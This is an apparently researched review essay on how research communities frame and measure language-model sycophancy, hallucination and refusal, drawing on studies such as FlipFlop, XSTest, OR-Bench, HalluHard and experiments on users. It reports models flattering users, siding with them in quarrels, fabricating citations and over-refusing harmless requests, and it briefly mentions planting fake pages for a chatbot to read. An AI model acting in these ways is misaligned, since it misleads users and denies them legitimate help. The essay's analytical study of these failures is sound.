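# How Research Communities Frame Sycophancy, Hallucination and Refusal in Language Models, and Why Their Fixes Conflict

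## Three behaviors, five research communities and what a framing does

Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Roughly, sycophancy is when a model agrees or flatters too much, hallucination is when it makes things up, and refusal is when it declines to help. Researchers in natural language processing, human-computer interaction, fairness, alignment and security all study these behaviors, but they start from different ideas of what has gone wrong. They therefore propose different fixes, some of which conflict.

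In a hypothetical exchange, a user tells a chatbot that they stopped taking their blood pressure pills because they feel fine, and asks whether that was sensible. A sycophantic reply would congratulate the user on listening to their body. A reply with a hallucination might discuss the effects of stopping and cite a clinical trial, with journal and year, that nobody ever ran. A refusal would say only that the chatbot cannot discuss medication. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so feeling fine is poor evidence that a person can do without the pills. A useful reply would explain that and send the user back to whoever prescribed them.

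### The behaviors and some basic terms

The congratulation is an example of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the situation warrant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines the term similarly, though studies differ on what counts.

The invented trial is a *hallucination*, which is plausible output that is false or that its source does not support. The reply would contain a hallucination even if the advice around the citation were sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists fabricated information among the failures that current systems still show.

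The reply about not discussing medication is a *refusal*, which means declining to do what the user asked, usually for safety or policy reasons. Researchers call it *over-refusal* when the request was harmless, as this one arguably was. *Abstention* means declining because of a lack of knowledge rather than a rule. A chatbot would be abstaining if it declined to judge because it had not seen the user's recent readings.

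A *language model* is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes a reply by predicting repeatedly, and the prediction step does not check whether a trial took place. Developers then usually add *preference training*. People compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, and the developers train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model toward replies that the reward model scores highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

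A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

### Five communities

The main venues for natural language processing (NLP) research are the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, such as ACL and EMNLP. A typical NLP study builds a benchmark and tests a set of models on it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that this approach is fast and scales well, but argues that the results are often disconnected from the settings in which people use the models. It suggests borrowing methods from human-computer interaction (HCI): experiments, participatory research (in which the people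 affected help shape the study) and grounded theory (which builds an explanation from interviews and observations). The leading HCI conference is CHI, where work on language models is now common enough to have its own systematic review, *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025).

Fairness researchers study whether systems treat groups of people differently, often by auditing systems already in use or by working with the people they affect. Their two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, both began in 2018. Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers and users intend, and why training so often produces something else. They train models under controlled conditions, provoke failures deliberately (*red teaming*) and examine what happens inside the network. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI safety, the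 wider field that includes alignment, has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own. Its work appears at general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and much of it as preprints and blog posts.

Security researchers publish at venues such as the USENIX Security Symposium and, for machine learning, SaTML. They start with a *threat model*, which states who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what needs protecting, and then they attack the system. This focus on an attacker separates their work from alignment research. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes security as mostly concerned with deliberate adversaries, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) likewise distinguishes intentional attacks from unintentional failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adds that threat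 modeling protects a system from its surroundings, while a safety assessment looks for harm that the system does to them. Security and safety still overlap, because a successful attack can produce exactly the behavior that safety researchers want to prevent.

The same exchange looks different from each of these positions.

| Community | Usual question | Likely reading of the blood pressure exchange |
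| --- | --- | --- |
| NLP | Does the output match the evidence? | The trial does not exist, and the praise endorses a mistaken inference. |
| HCI | What does the output do to the person? | The user may stay off the pills, or trust advice more because it carries a citation. |
| Fairness | Who gets worse service? | The refusal costs most to a user who has no doctor to ask, and the reply might change with the user's dialect or age. |
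| Alignment | What did training reward? | Raters may have liked praise and confident detail, and developers may have rewarded caution. |
| Security | What could an adversary do with this? | A rewording may get past the refusal, and an attacker could plant a fake trial on a web page that the chatbot reads. |

None of these readings is wrong, and a careful researcher might hold all five. They differ in what they put first.

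### Framing

In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable or memorable. In his account, frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. His example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Journalists who used it presented a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged them to be atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

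The four functions apply easily to the congratulating reply. In an alignment framing, the problem is unwarranted praise, the cause is a reward model that learned from people who enjoy praise, the judgment is that the developer has taught the system to please when it should inform, and the remedy is to change the reward. In an HCI framing, the problem is that the user now feels more confident about going untreated. The cause is partly a design that delivers agreement in a warm and expert voice, the judgment concerns the user's ability to make an informed decision, and the remedy may be to change the interface without retraining the model.

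Entman argues that what a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes, and he illustrates this with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the sure option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it. When the same option was described as "400 people will die", 22% did. Researchers who have worked on a problem for years are presumably harder to sway than people answering a one-off question. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody, and that a text need not perform all four functions. For research papers, the functions are best used as a checklist, and the ones a paper omits are often the informative ones. For example, a benchmark paper may define a problem very precisely but offer no cause.

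Framing also happens when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, report on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. A subsidiary of the company, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Managers asked for better "lead quality". The staff agreed that a good lead was someone a given dealer would finance, so the task became matching people to dealers. But few dealers shared their decisions, and the data for that task did not exist.

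The team turned to credit scores. Market analysis suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team defined "quality" as a score above 500 and used the models to sort people into two groups. But the scores came as ranges, and many records fell in the range from 476 to 525, which straddled the cutoff. For those people, the models did at best slightly better than chance. The company eventually halted the project.

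Each formulation implied a different solution. When the task was matching, the team needed dealers to report their decisions, and almost every applicant had some chance of reaching a dealer. After the task became a cutoff at 500, the team needed better data for predicting credit scores, which it considered buying, and applicants below the line might reach no dealer. Asked why the project failed, a business analyst talked about how hard it is to predict bad credit. He no longer mentioned how hard it is to define a good lead. Passi and Barocas do not say which version is fairer. Matching repeats the dealers' past preferences, including their biases, while the cutoff might push dealers to consider people they would otherwise have turned away.

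One project about car loans proves nothing about chatbots, but the same mechanism applies to them fairly easily. Suppose a team measures sycophancy as the share of questions on which a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. By that measure, a model that never changes its answer is free of sycophancy, and the congratulation in the blood pressure exchange doesn't count as sycophancy because the chatbot had given no earlier answer to drop. Similarly, if a team measures safety as the share of dangerous requests that a model declines, a chatbot that declines every question about medication will score very well.

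### How separate are the communities?

Differences in framing would matter less if researchers read each other's work and wrote papers together across these lines, because somebody would notice the empty boxes. The largest study of this question is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). It covers the 6,442 papers whose main topic was AI safety or AI ethics, out of 102,329 published at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. Roytburg and Miller used these papers to build a network linking researchers who had written a paper together.

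Their main measure is *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In this network, it is the share of ties that join two researchers with the same label. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. They also report that about 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the two groups.

Roytburg and Miller compiled lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, scored each paper by which list it matched more, and labeled each author from their papers' combined score. An author is "pure" only if every match comes from one list. The network consists of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, of whom 27.0% were pure safety, 22.0% pure ethics and 51.0% mixed.

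The 83.1% is puzzling because Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", yet half of the people in the network are neither. Their subtotals help explain it. Of the ties that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% stay within safety, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. For every 1,000 ties that involve a safety researcher, 735 therefore stay within safety and 265 leave. If all 265 go to ethics researchers, and make up the 31.8% of ethics ties that leave ethics, there must be about 568 ties within ethics. The overall share within a group is then (735 + 568) / (735 + 568 + 265), or 83.1%, which matches the published figure. So the calculation appears to include only two categories. Either the mixed authors were assigned to safety or ethics, in which case many "safety" researchers also publish on ethics, or their ties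 were excluded, in which case the figure describes only the less mixed half of the field.

With two groups of these proportions, pairing people at random would already put about 51% of ties inside a group, so only the rise from 51% to 83% needs explaining. Part of that rise comes from the scoring method, because two people who write a safety paper together both get that paper's keywords in their scores, which pushes them toward the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with networks in which they shuffled labels or rewired ties at random. Shuffling and rewiring also break this link between coauthorship and labels, so the comparison does not show how much homophily would remain without it.

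The bridging claim is weaker than the homophily claim. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics (the abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the detailed results count authors). When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the usual structure of co-authorship networks, in which a few prolific people connect everyone, rather than from the divide between the two fields.

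The distances are also smaller than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, a real gap from the 21.5% in the networks with shuffled labels. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are connected within the same distance, so by this measure ethics researchers are farther from each other than from safety researchers.

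There is probably a divide between safety and ethics, then, but its size is uncertain and it is only one of several. The study's 12 conferences do not include CHI or any of the main security venues, and the instructions for filtering papers listed work on traditional cybersecurity threats as an example of what to exclude. About a third of the papers came from NLP venues, but the study divides them between safety and ethics instead of treating NLP as a separate group. The keyword lists include "jailbreaking", "truthfulness" and "misinformation", but not sycophancy, hallucination or refusal.

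A study using a different method also found little engagement between AI safety and ethics research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,555 papers on how far each engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Much of this is to be expected, since a paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to discuss the other field. But 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field at all, which is stronger evidence of a divide. The two fields share many problems, including poor benchmarks and the question of whose values a system should follow, but none of the 59 papers that seriously bridged the fields dealt with robustness to attack. The study's list of risks also shows how a topic can be assigned to only one field. It puts sycophancy under safety and emotional over-reliance on AI under ethics,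 although a flattering chatbot could plausibly cause both.

Counting papers can hide what researchers do. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Of the 93, 77 identified with more than one research area, which is a good reason to attribute a framing to a body of work and not to everyone in a field. Most came through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the sample probably overstates how many researchers work across areas. Even so, technical researchers reported the least collaboration across disciplines, and they rated studies with human subjects lower, relative to other methods, than sociotechnical researchers did. Money and time are part of the reason. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had designed a study of people using AI that would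 have cost about $300,000, but could not run it after losing a grant.

The best evidence for NLP is older. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and Abdalla, 2023) analyzed about 3.1 million citations from some 77,000 NLP papers. Its index of how widely the field cites other disciplines fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest value on record. Less than 8% of citations went to linguistics and less than 3% to mathematics and psychology. The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they describe the citation habits NLP researchers brought to these three behaviors, not what they have done since.

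## Natural language processing: an answer that departs from the evidence

NLP researchers also brought a method from older tasks such as translation and summarization. They give a system an input, decide in advance what a correct output has to match, and count the outputs that don't. The method fits all three behaviors as long as there is a reference. For hallucination, the reference is a source document or an established fact. For sycophancy, it is the known answer to a question, which stays the same whatever the user thinks. For refusal, it is a label marking a request as harmless or harmful.

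The best argument for comparing replies with a reference is that people are bad at noticing these errors unaided. A fabricated citation looks like a real one, a model that politely changes its answer can seem open-minded, and an unnecessary refusal can sound responsible. The comparison does not depend on how the reply sounds. Other researchers can repeat it on later models, and developers can train models to do better on it.

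### Hallucination: faithful to a source or true of the world

In computer vision, "hallucination" originally had a positive meaning, which was filling in plausible detail, for example to sharpen a blurry image. Ji, Lee and colleagues explain in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) that in text generation the word came to mean output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. They distinguish *faithfulness*, which is consistency with a given source, from *factuality*, which is agreement with facts about the world. They take this distinction from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020).

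One of the news articles in the earlier study reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A summarization system summarized this as a bid by "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 election. The name and the party are errors of both faithfulness and factuality. The year is correct but does not appear in the article, so it is an error of faithfulness only. Conversely, if the article had misreported the number of votes, a summary that repeated the mistake would have been faithful to the article but factually wrong.

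Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may add background as long as it is true. To see how often it was, they had four systems summarize 500 BBC articles in one sentence each, and three trained annotators marked whatever the article did not support. For each system, between 73% and 79% of the summaries contained at least one word that all three had marked. The systems had been trained on summary sentences written by BBC journalists, and 77% of the journalists' sentences for the same 500 articles also contained such a word. The researchers presumed without checking that the journalists' additions were true, but had the annotators check the systems' additions. Depending on the system, all three annotators judged only 3% to 11% of the summaries with unsupported material to be factually correct.

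Even a true addition can count as hallucination. Ji and colleagues include the case where a model recites someone's real phone number from its training data, because the number is not in the source.

Both papers also sort errors by their relation to the source, but they draw the boundary differently. For Ji and colleagues, an *intrinsic* error contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An *extrinsic* error is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a line about Chinese vaccine trials in the summary of an article that doesn't mention them. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic when it misuses material from the source, even if the source doesn't contradict the result. One of their examples describes Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate", which the article does not confirm.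 Under Ji and colleagues' definition, that error is extrinsic.

A score that uses a reference can still measure faithfulness poorly. ROUGE, the standard measure for summaries at the time, counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. Its scores correlated with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness at below 0.2, compared with 0.43 for a classifier trained to recognize whether one text follows from another.

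Some recent work merges the two standards. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) puts factual errors, logical contradictions and fabrications under one definition. But models still rank differently on each standard. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on both for *The FACTS Leaderboard*. On factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7%. On long answers that had to stick to a given document, o3 scored 36.2% and Gemini scored 69.9%. If a developer publishes a single "hallucination rate", its choice of standard can therefore reverse the ranking.

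### Sycophancy: asking twice

In a pushback test, the researcher asks a question with a known answer, challenges the reply, asks again if necessary, and counts the changed answers. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, called their version the FlipFlop experiment. A program played the user and asked ten models questions from seven classification tasks, including science and law. It then sent one of five challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong. If the model rambled, the program asked for a final answer. The main score is final accuracy minus initial accuracy, so a negative score means that accuracy fell after the challenge.

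Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The drop depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. Accuracy fell by 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?", though neither challenge gives any evidence that the answer was wrong.

A changed answer can be a correction, so the change in accuracy is more informative than the number of flips. GPT-4 initially got 88.4% of its answers right. When challenged, it dropped 10.4% of its correct answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones, so it was about three times as likely to drop a wrong answer. But it had far more correct answers to lose. Dropping them lowered accuracy by about 9 points (10.4% of 88.4), while dropping wrong answers could raise it by only 3.5 points if every replacement was right. The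 reported loss was 6.4 points.

Another design puts the user's opinion into the question. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked Google's Flan-PaLM models whether they agreed. All but the smallest model rejected almost every one. When the prompt added that the user (in one example, a mathematics professor) believed the sum, the models tended to accept it. This is the NLP approach to sycophancy at its most convincing, because the models rejected the same sums when the prompt gave no opinion, which rules out ignorance as the cause of their errors.

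### Refusal: harmless requests that look harmful

Ordinary questions rarely trigger refusals, so a test for over-refusal needs requests that are harmless but look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such prompts, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word in a harmless sense (killing a Python process), some place the violence in a video game, and others ask about historical events or a fictional character's private details. *XSTest* also includes 200 harmful prompts, such as a question about killing a person, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. Without them, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

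Three of the researchers read the replies and sorted them into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Meta's Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. For example, it would not explain how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*. A small model from Mistral refused almost none of the harmless prompts, but it fully complied with 64% of the harmful ones. GPT-4 did well on both kinds of prompt. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the failing models had learned to react to words like "kill" more than to the request around them. They could not confirm this because the training data were not public, but the pattern of failures is consistent with it.

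Handwritten tests go out of date as models improve. A year later, newer models passed nearly all of XSTest, and *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated test creation. Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, wrote 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one as five prompts that should be safe but might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. If they rejected one, a model without safety training answered it, and the prompt could still be included if the three models judged the answer safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. The benchmark also has a hard subset of about 1,000 of these prompts, each refused by at least three leading models, and 600 toxic prompts as a control.

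Across 32 models, the ones that refused toxic prompts more often also refused harmless prompts more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is roughly what one would expect if developers were mostly adjusting how cautious a model is, without improving its ability to distinguish the two.

The weak point is the reference, since a prompt counts as harmless if most of a chosen panel of models judged it so. Cui and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the prompts that passed the panel are really toxic. But they left Claude 3 Opus off the panel because it was too conservative and agreed less with the others, and the Claude 3 models then refused 91% to 96% of the hard subset. That result may well be fair, since Anthropic's own later report also described Claude 3 as prone to over-refusal. Still, one of the prompts asks about "legitimate ways to protect my assets from being discovered",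 which could come from someone hiding savings from a thief or from a spouse in a divorce.

### How well the remedies work

If the problem is that an answer does not match a reference, the natural remedies are to supply the reference, check the answer against it, or train the model to stay consistent with it.

*Retrieval* supplies the evidence by searching for documents and adding the relevant passages to the prompt for the model to answer from. On well-documented topics, few errors remain. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows error rates of 1.1% to 3.7% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 on three tests of long answers. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the range is 0.7% to 1.0%.

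Harder questions give a very different picture. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-ups. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. Without web search, the same version of GPT-5 averaged 64.8%. Some of the gap comes from the scoring rule, since a true statement with a bad citation fails. Web search cut the average for Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and for the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 from 53.8% to 38.2%. On research questions, the two kinds of failure responded differently:

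| Model | Bad reference, no search | Bad reference, with search | Unsupported content, no search | Unsupported content, with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search got rid of most of the invented papers. The remaining errors are largely failures of faithfulness, much like those in the BBC summaries. The model cites a real paper but attributes something to it that is not in it. According to Fan and colleagues, this is partly because the models often could not open the PDFs they had found.

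*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), a study of a search system for a scientific facility, supports the same conclusion. It kept the retrieval fixed and changed the model that writes the answer. Across ten models, recall of the essential facts stayed between 58.1% and 70.3%, while the hallucination rate ranged from 5.6% to 30.6%. The most faithful was Gemma 4, an open model with only 31 billion parameters. So good retrieval contributes a lot to an answer's completeness, but it does not guarantee that the model will report the documents accurately.

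*Claim checking* happens after the model has written its answer. A checker splits the answer into single claims, searches for evidence on each one, selects the relevant passages and decides whether they support the claim. The system can then remove or rewrite any claim that fails. The splitting seems to work well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the answer and three that the splitter had missed. But *ElementCheck* (2026) treats splitting as a source of instability and tries to rely on it less. Both can be right, because each claim can be accurate even if the set of claims changes with how finely the checker divides the text.

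Judging the evidence is harder. An earlier checker, SAFE, reads only search-result snippets, so it can reject a true claim whose support is in a table or a footnote. The checker that Fan and colleagues built for their benchmark opens the full text, including PDFs, and runs up to five rounds of search per claim. It agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supports a claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE and 92.5% between the two humans. The comparison covers only about 120 claims, but it suggests that deleting every claim that fails the check would remove some good ones. Checking in finer detail also takes more computing and time, as *ElementCheck* notes, and a long answer contains many claims. The extra computing and time are probably acceptable for a legal memo but less so for a chat reply.

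*Fine-tuning on contrasting examples* changes the model itself. The examples vary what the model should ignore and keep what should decide the answer the same. Wei and colleagues took labeled items from 17 public NLP datasets, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and turned each into a true or false claim. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim, and trained the model to give the correct answer either way. Before training, they removed every claim that the model got wrong when no opinion was attached. Training on claims the model can't answer correctly wouldn't teach it that the truth is independent of the user's opinion, and might teach it to guess.

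After this training, the larger models rejected nearly all the false sums even when the user believed them, although the training data contained no arithmetic. The smallest model got worse and accepted all of them. The gains were much smaller on political and philosophical questions with no correct answer, where the models matched the user's view 5% to 10% less often.

Laban and colleagues tried something similar on a small Mistral model. In half of the training conversations, the right response to a challenge was to change the answer. When the examples came from a single task, the loss of accuracy after a challenge grew from 9.5 points to 17.3 or more. With three tasks, 40 challenges and some ordinary instruction data, it shrank to 3.8. On the hardest tasks and challenges, which they had kept out of the training, it was still 12.9, about half of what it had been. Apologies nearly disappeared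 in every version, so a model can evidently learn to sound firmer even when challenges lower its accuracy more than before.

For over-refusal, Röttger and colleagues suggested training on contrasting pairs like their own but did not test the idea. The fine-tuning results all date from 2023 and come from models far weaker than those of 2026, so they are more useful for showing how the method can go wrong than for predicting how well it would work now.

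### What a reference cannot score

Once a reference exists, testing is easy. Cui and colleagues searched the replies to their 80,000 prompts for typical refusal phrases, and on samples from two models the results differed from GPT-4's grading by only 1.2% and 2.4%. Because the prompts stay the same, researchers can also compare versions of a model. Between 2023 and 2024, GPT-3.5's refusal rate on the hard subset fell from 57% to 13%. The later version also refused only 62% of the toxic prompts, which a test with only harmless requests would have missed.

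But many conversations have no reference to check an answer against. For example, nobody can look up how much praise a business plan deserves. For the political questions, Wei and colleagues could measure only whether the model's answer changed with the user's, not whether either was right. Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary" because a model can help with part of a request or offer a safer version of it.

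The scores also measure only the text, not its effect on the user. XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, however inaccurate, so a model could pass by making things up. HalluHard gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong detail about a statistics paper. In the blood pressure exchange, a claim checker would flag the invented clinical trial but would not record whether the user believed it or went back to taking the pills.

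## Human-computer interaction: an effect on the person using the model

HCI research starts with questions like whether the user in the blood pressure exchange goes back to the pills. A reply does most of its good or harm by influencing the person who reads it. The invented trial has little effect if the user realizes it is invented, but if it persuades them to stay off the pills, they may have a stroke.

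The text of a reply is a poor guide to its effect on the user. In several experiments, users rated bad advice as highly as good advice, or higher. A reply can also validate users while contradicting them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model that answers "You did what's right for you." A test for agreement with the user's stated claim would not flag this reply, because the reply contradicts the claim. Cheng and colleagues call affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image *social sycophancy*.

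### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with human advisers. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They measured how often replies affirmed the user's action, counting only replies that clearly took a side. On the advice requests, humans affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with 51% of the Reddit posters and affirmed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

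The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans, is easy to misread because it matches the average of those three results (48, 51 and 47), which are in percentage points. On the advice requests, the models affirmed users about 87% of the time, more than twice the human rate. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked posts that the forum had condemned.

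The score also leaves out replies that take no clear side, so for the median model only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies counted. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that human annotators could not reliably separate implicit approval from neutrality, and report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. The human advice came from professional columnists and Reddit users, often in top-voted comments, and a friend might well be more flattering than they were.

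Three preregistered experiments then tested the effect on 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either took their side or, like the forum, blamed them, and wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair things. The table shows how these ratings changed when the reply took the participant's side.

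| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a "human" or an "AI" label | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Of the people who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Participants still rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more (by 6% to 9% where the paper gives percentages) and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. A warmer tone made no significant difference to their judgments of the dispute. Labeling a reply as AI-written didn't either, although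 people trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them.

The main difficulty is that the experiments compare an approving chatbot with a critical one, so part of the measured difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. According to the 2025 version, the critical chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody established who had been at fault, so some of the participants who felt they were in the right probably were. The imagined disputes avoid that problem, but participants had nothing at stake in them. All three experiments recorded what people intended just after reading the reply, and nobody checked whether they later apologized.

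### Bad help that feels like good help

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to improve two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. Each program contained four deliberate mistakes, such as failing to shuffle the data before splitting it. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same notes about what the student had misunderstood, but only one was instructed to go along with those misunderstandings.

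Students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement with the chatbot that corrected them and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The 4.8% is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They followed unhelpful advice in 47.4% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% of those with the one that corrected them. Yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

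Before and after each task, students took a quiz in which they rated how sure they were that statements about the program were true. The sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change how many statements they judged correctly. But it lowered their scores when the researchers weighted each answer by confidence, so the harm was mostly to how sure students were of the correct answers.

The sample is small and the results varied widely between students. The correcting chatbot also had an unusual advantage because its notes came from a model that had seen the solutions. The researchers encouraged students to bring their own theories to the chatbot. In pilot sessions, open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" had revealed little of what students believed, and the two chatbots responded to them alike. The gap therefore estimates how sycophancy can affect someone who arrives with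 a mistaken theory, not how it affects the average user.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) examines what people notice even if they miss that kind of agreement. In three samples totaling 877 people, participants read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else and rated the chatbot on a list of statements. The final scale has eight statements in three groups, which relate quite differently to what people thought of the chatbot. The table shows the correlations in the two samples that used the final scale (291 and 295 people).

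| Factor | Example statement | Trust | Intention to use | Perceived empathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 | 0.34, 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Excitement | Appeared excited to engage | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.45, 0.45 |

People distrusted flattery, liked enthusiasm and were nearly indifferent to agreement, though they found it empathetic. A developer who responded to complaints would therefore probably cut the flattery and leave the agreement that misled the students.

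This seems to conflict with the *Science* experiments, in which agreement raised trust. The likely explanation is that Rehani and colleagues had people watch a chatbot agree with a stranger, and agreement is presumably more persuasive when it concerns your own quarrel.

Rehani and colleagues also had three language models fill in the scale for 838 conversations, and concluded that automated raters can do the work of human ones. The models distinguished the sycophantic chatbot from the other one, but exaggerated the difference. On excitement, people in one sample gave the two chatbots 3.93 and 3.51 out of 5, while GPT-4 gave them 4.92 and 2.76. That is a substantial error if the aim is to measure how sycophantic a chatbot seems to people.

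### Noticing a false answer

Hallucination raises the same problem of what people notice. In an early experiment, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a warning helps. Each of 419 participants saw 18 general questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle fabrication and six a blatant one. In one case the subtle version changed "white" to "pale violet hue" and the blatant version changed it to neon green. About half of the participants also saw a notice, modeled on ChatGPT's own, that the answers might be inaccurate.

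The warning lowered belief in false answers without lowering belief in true ones. On a five-point accuracy scale, ratings of subtle fabrications fell from 3.29 to 3.13 and ratings of blatant ones from 2.56 to 2.30, while ratings of true answers stayed at about 4. This is a good result for such a simple measure, because a general warning could easily have made people suspicious of everything. But the effect is small. Participants recognized 25% of the subtle fabrications without the warning and 32% with it.

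The warning also led people to click "dislike" more often on false answers, but had no significant effect on "like" or "share". Overall, participants liked 52% of the subtle fabrications and 71% of the true answers. In a real product, those clicks can feed back into training, where they would reward true answers more often but still reward many false ones.

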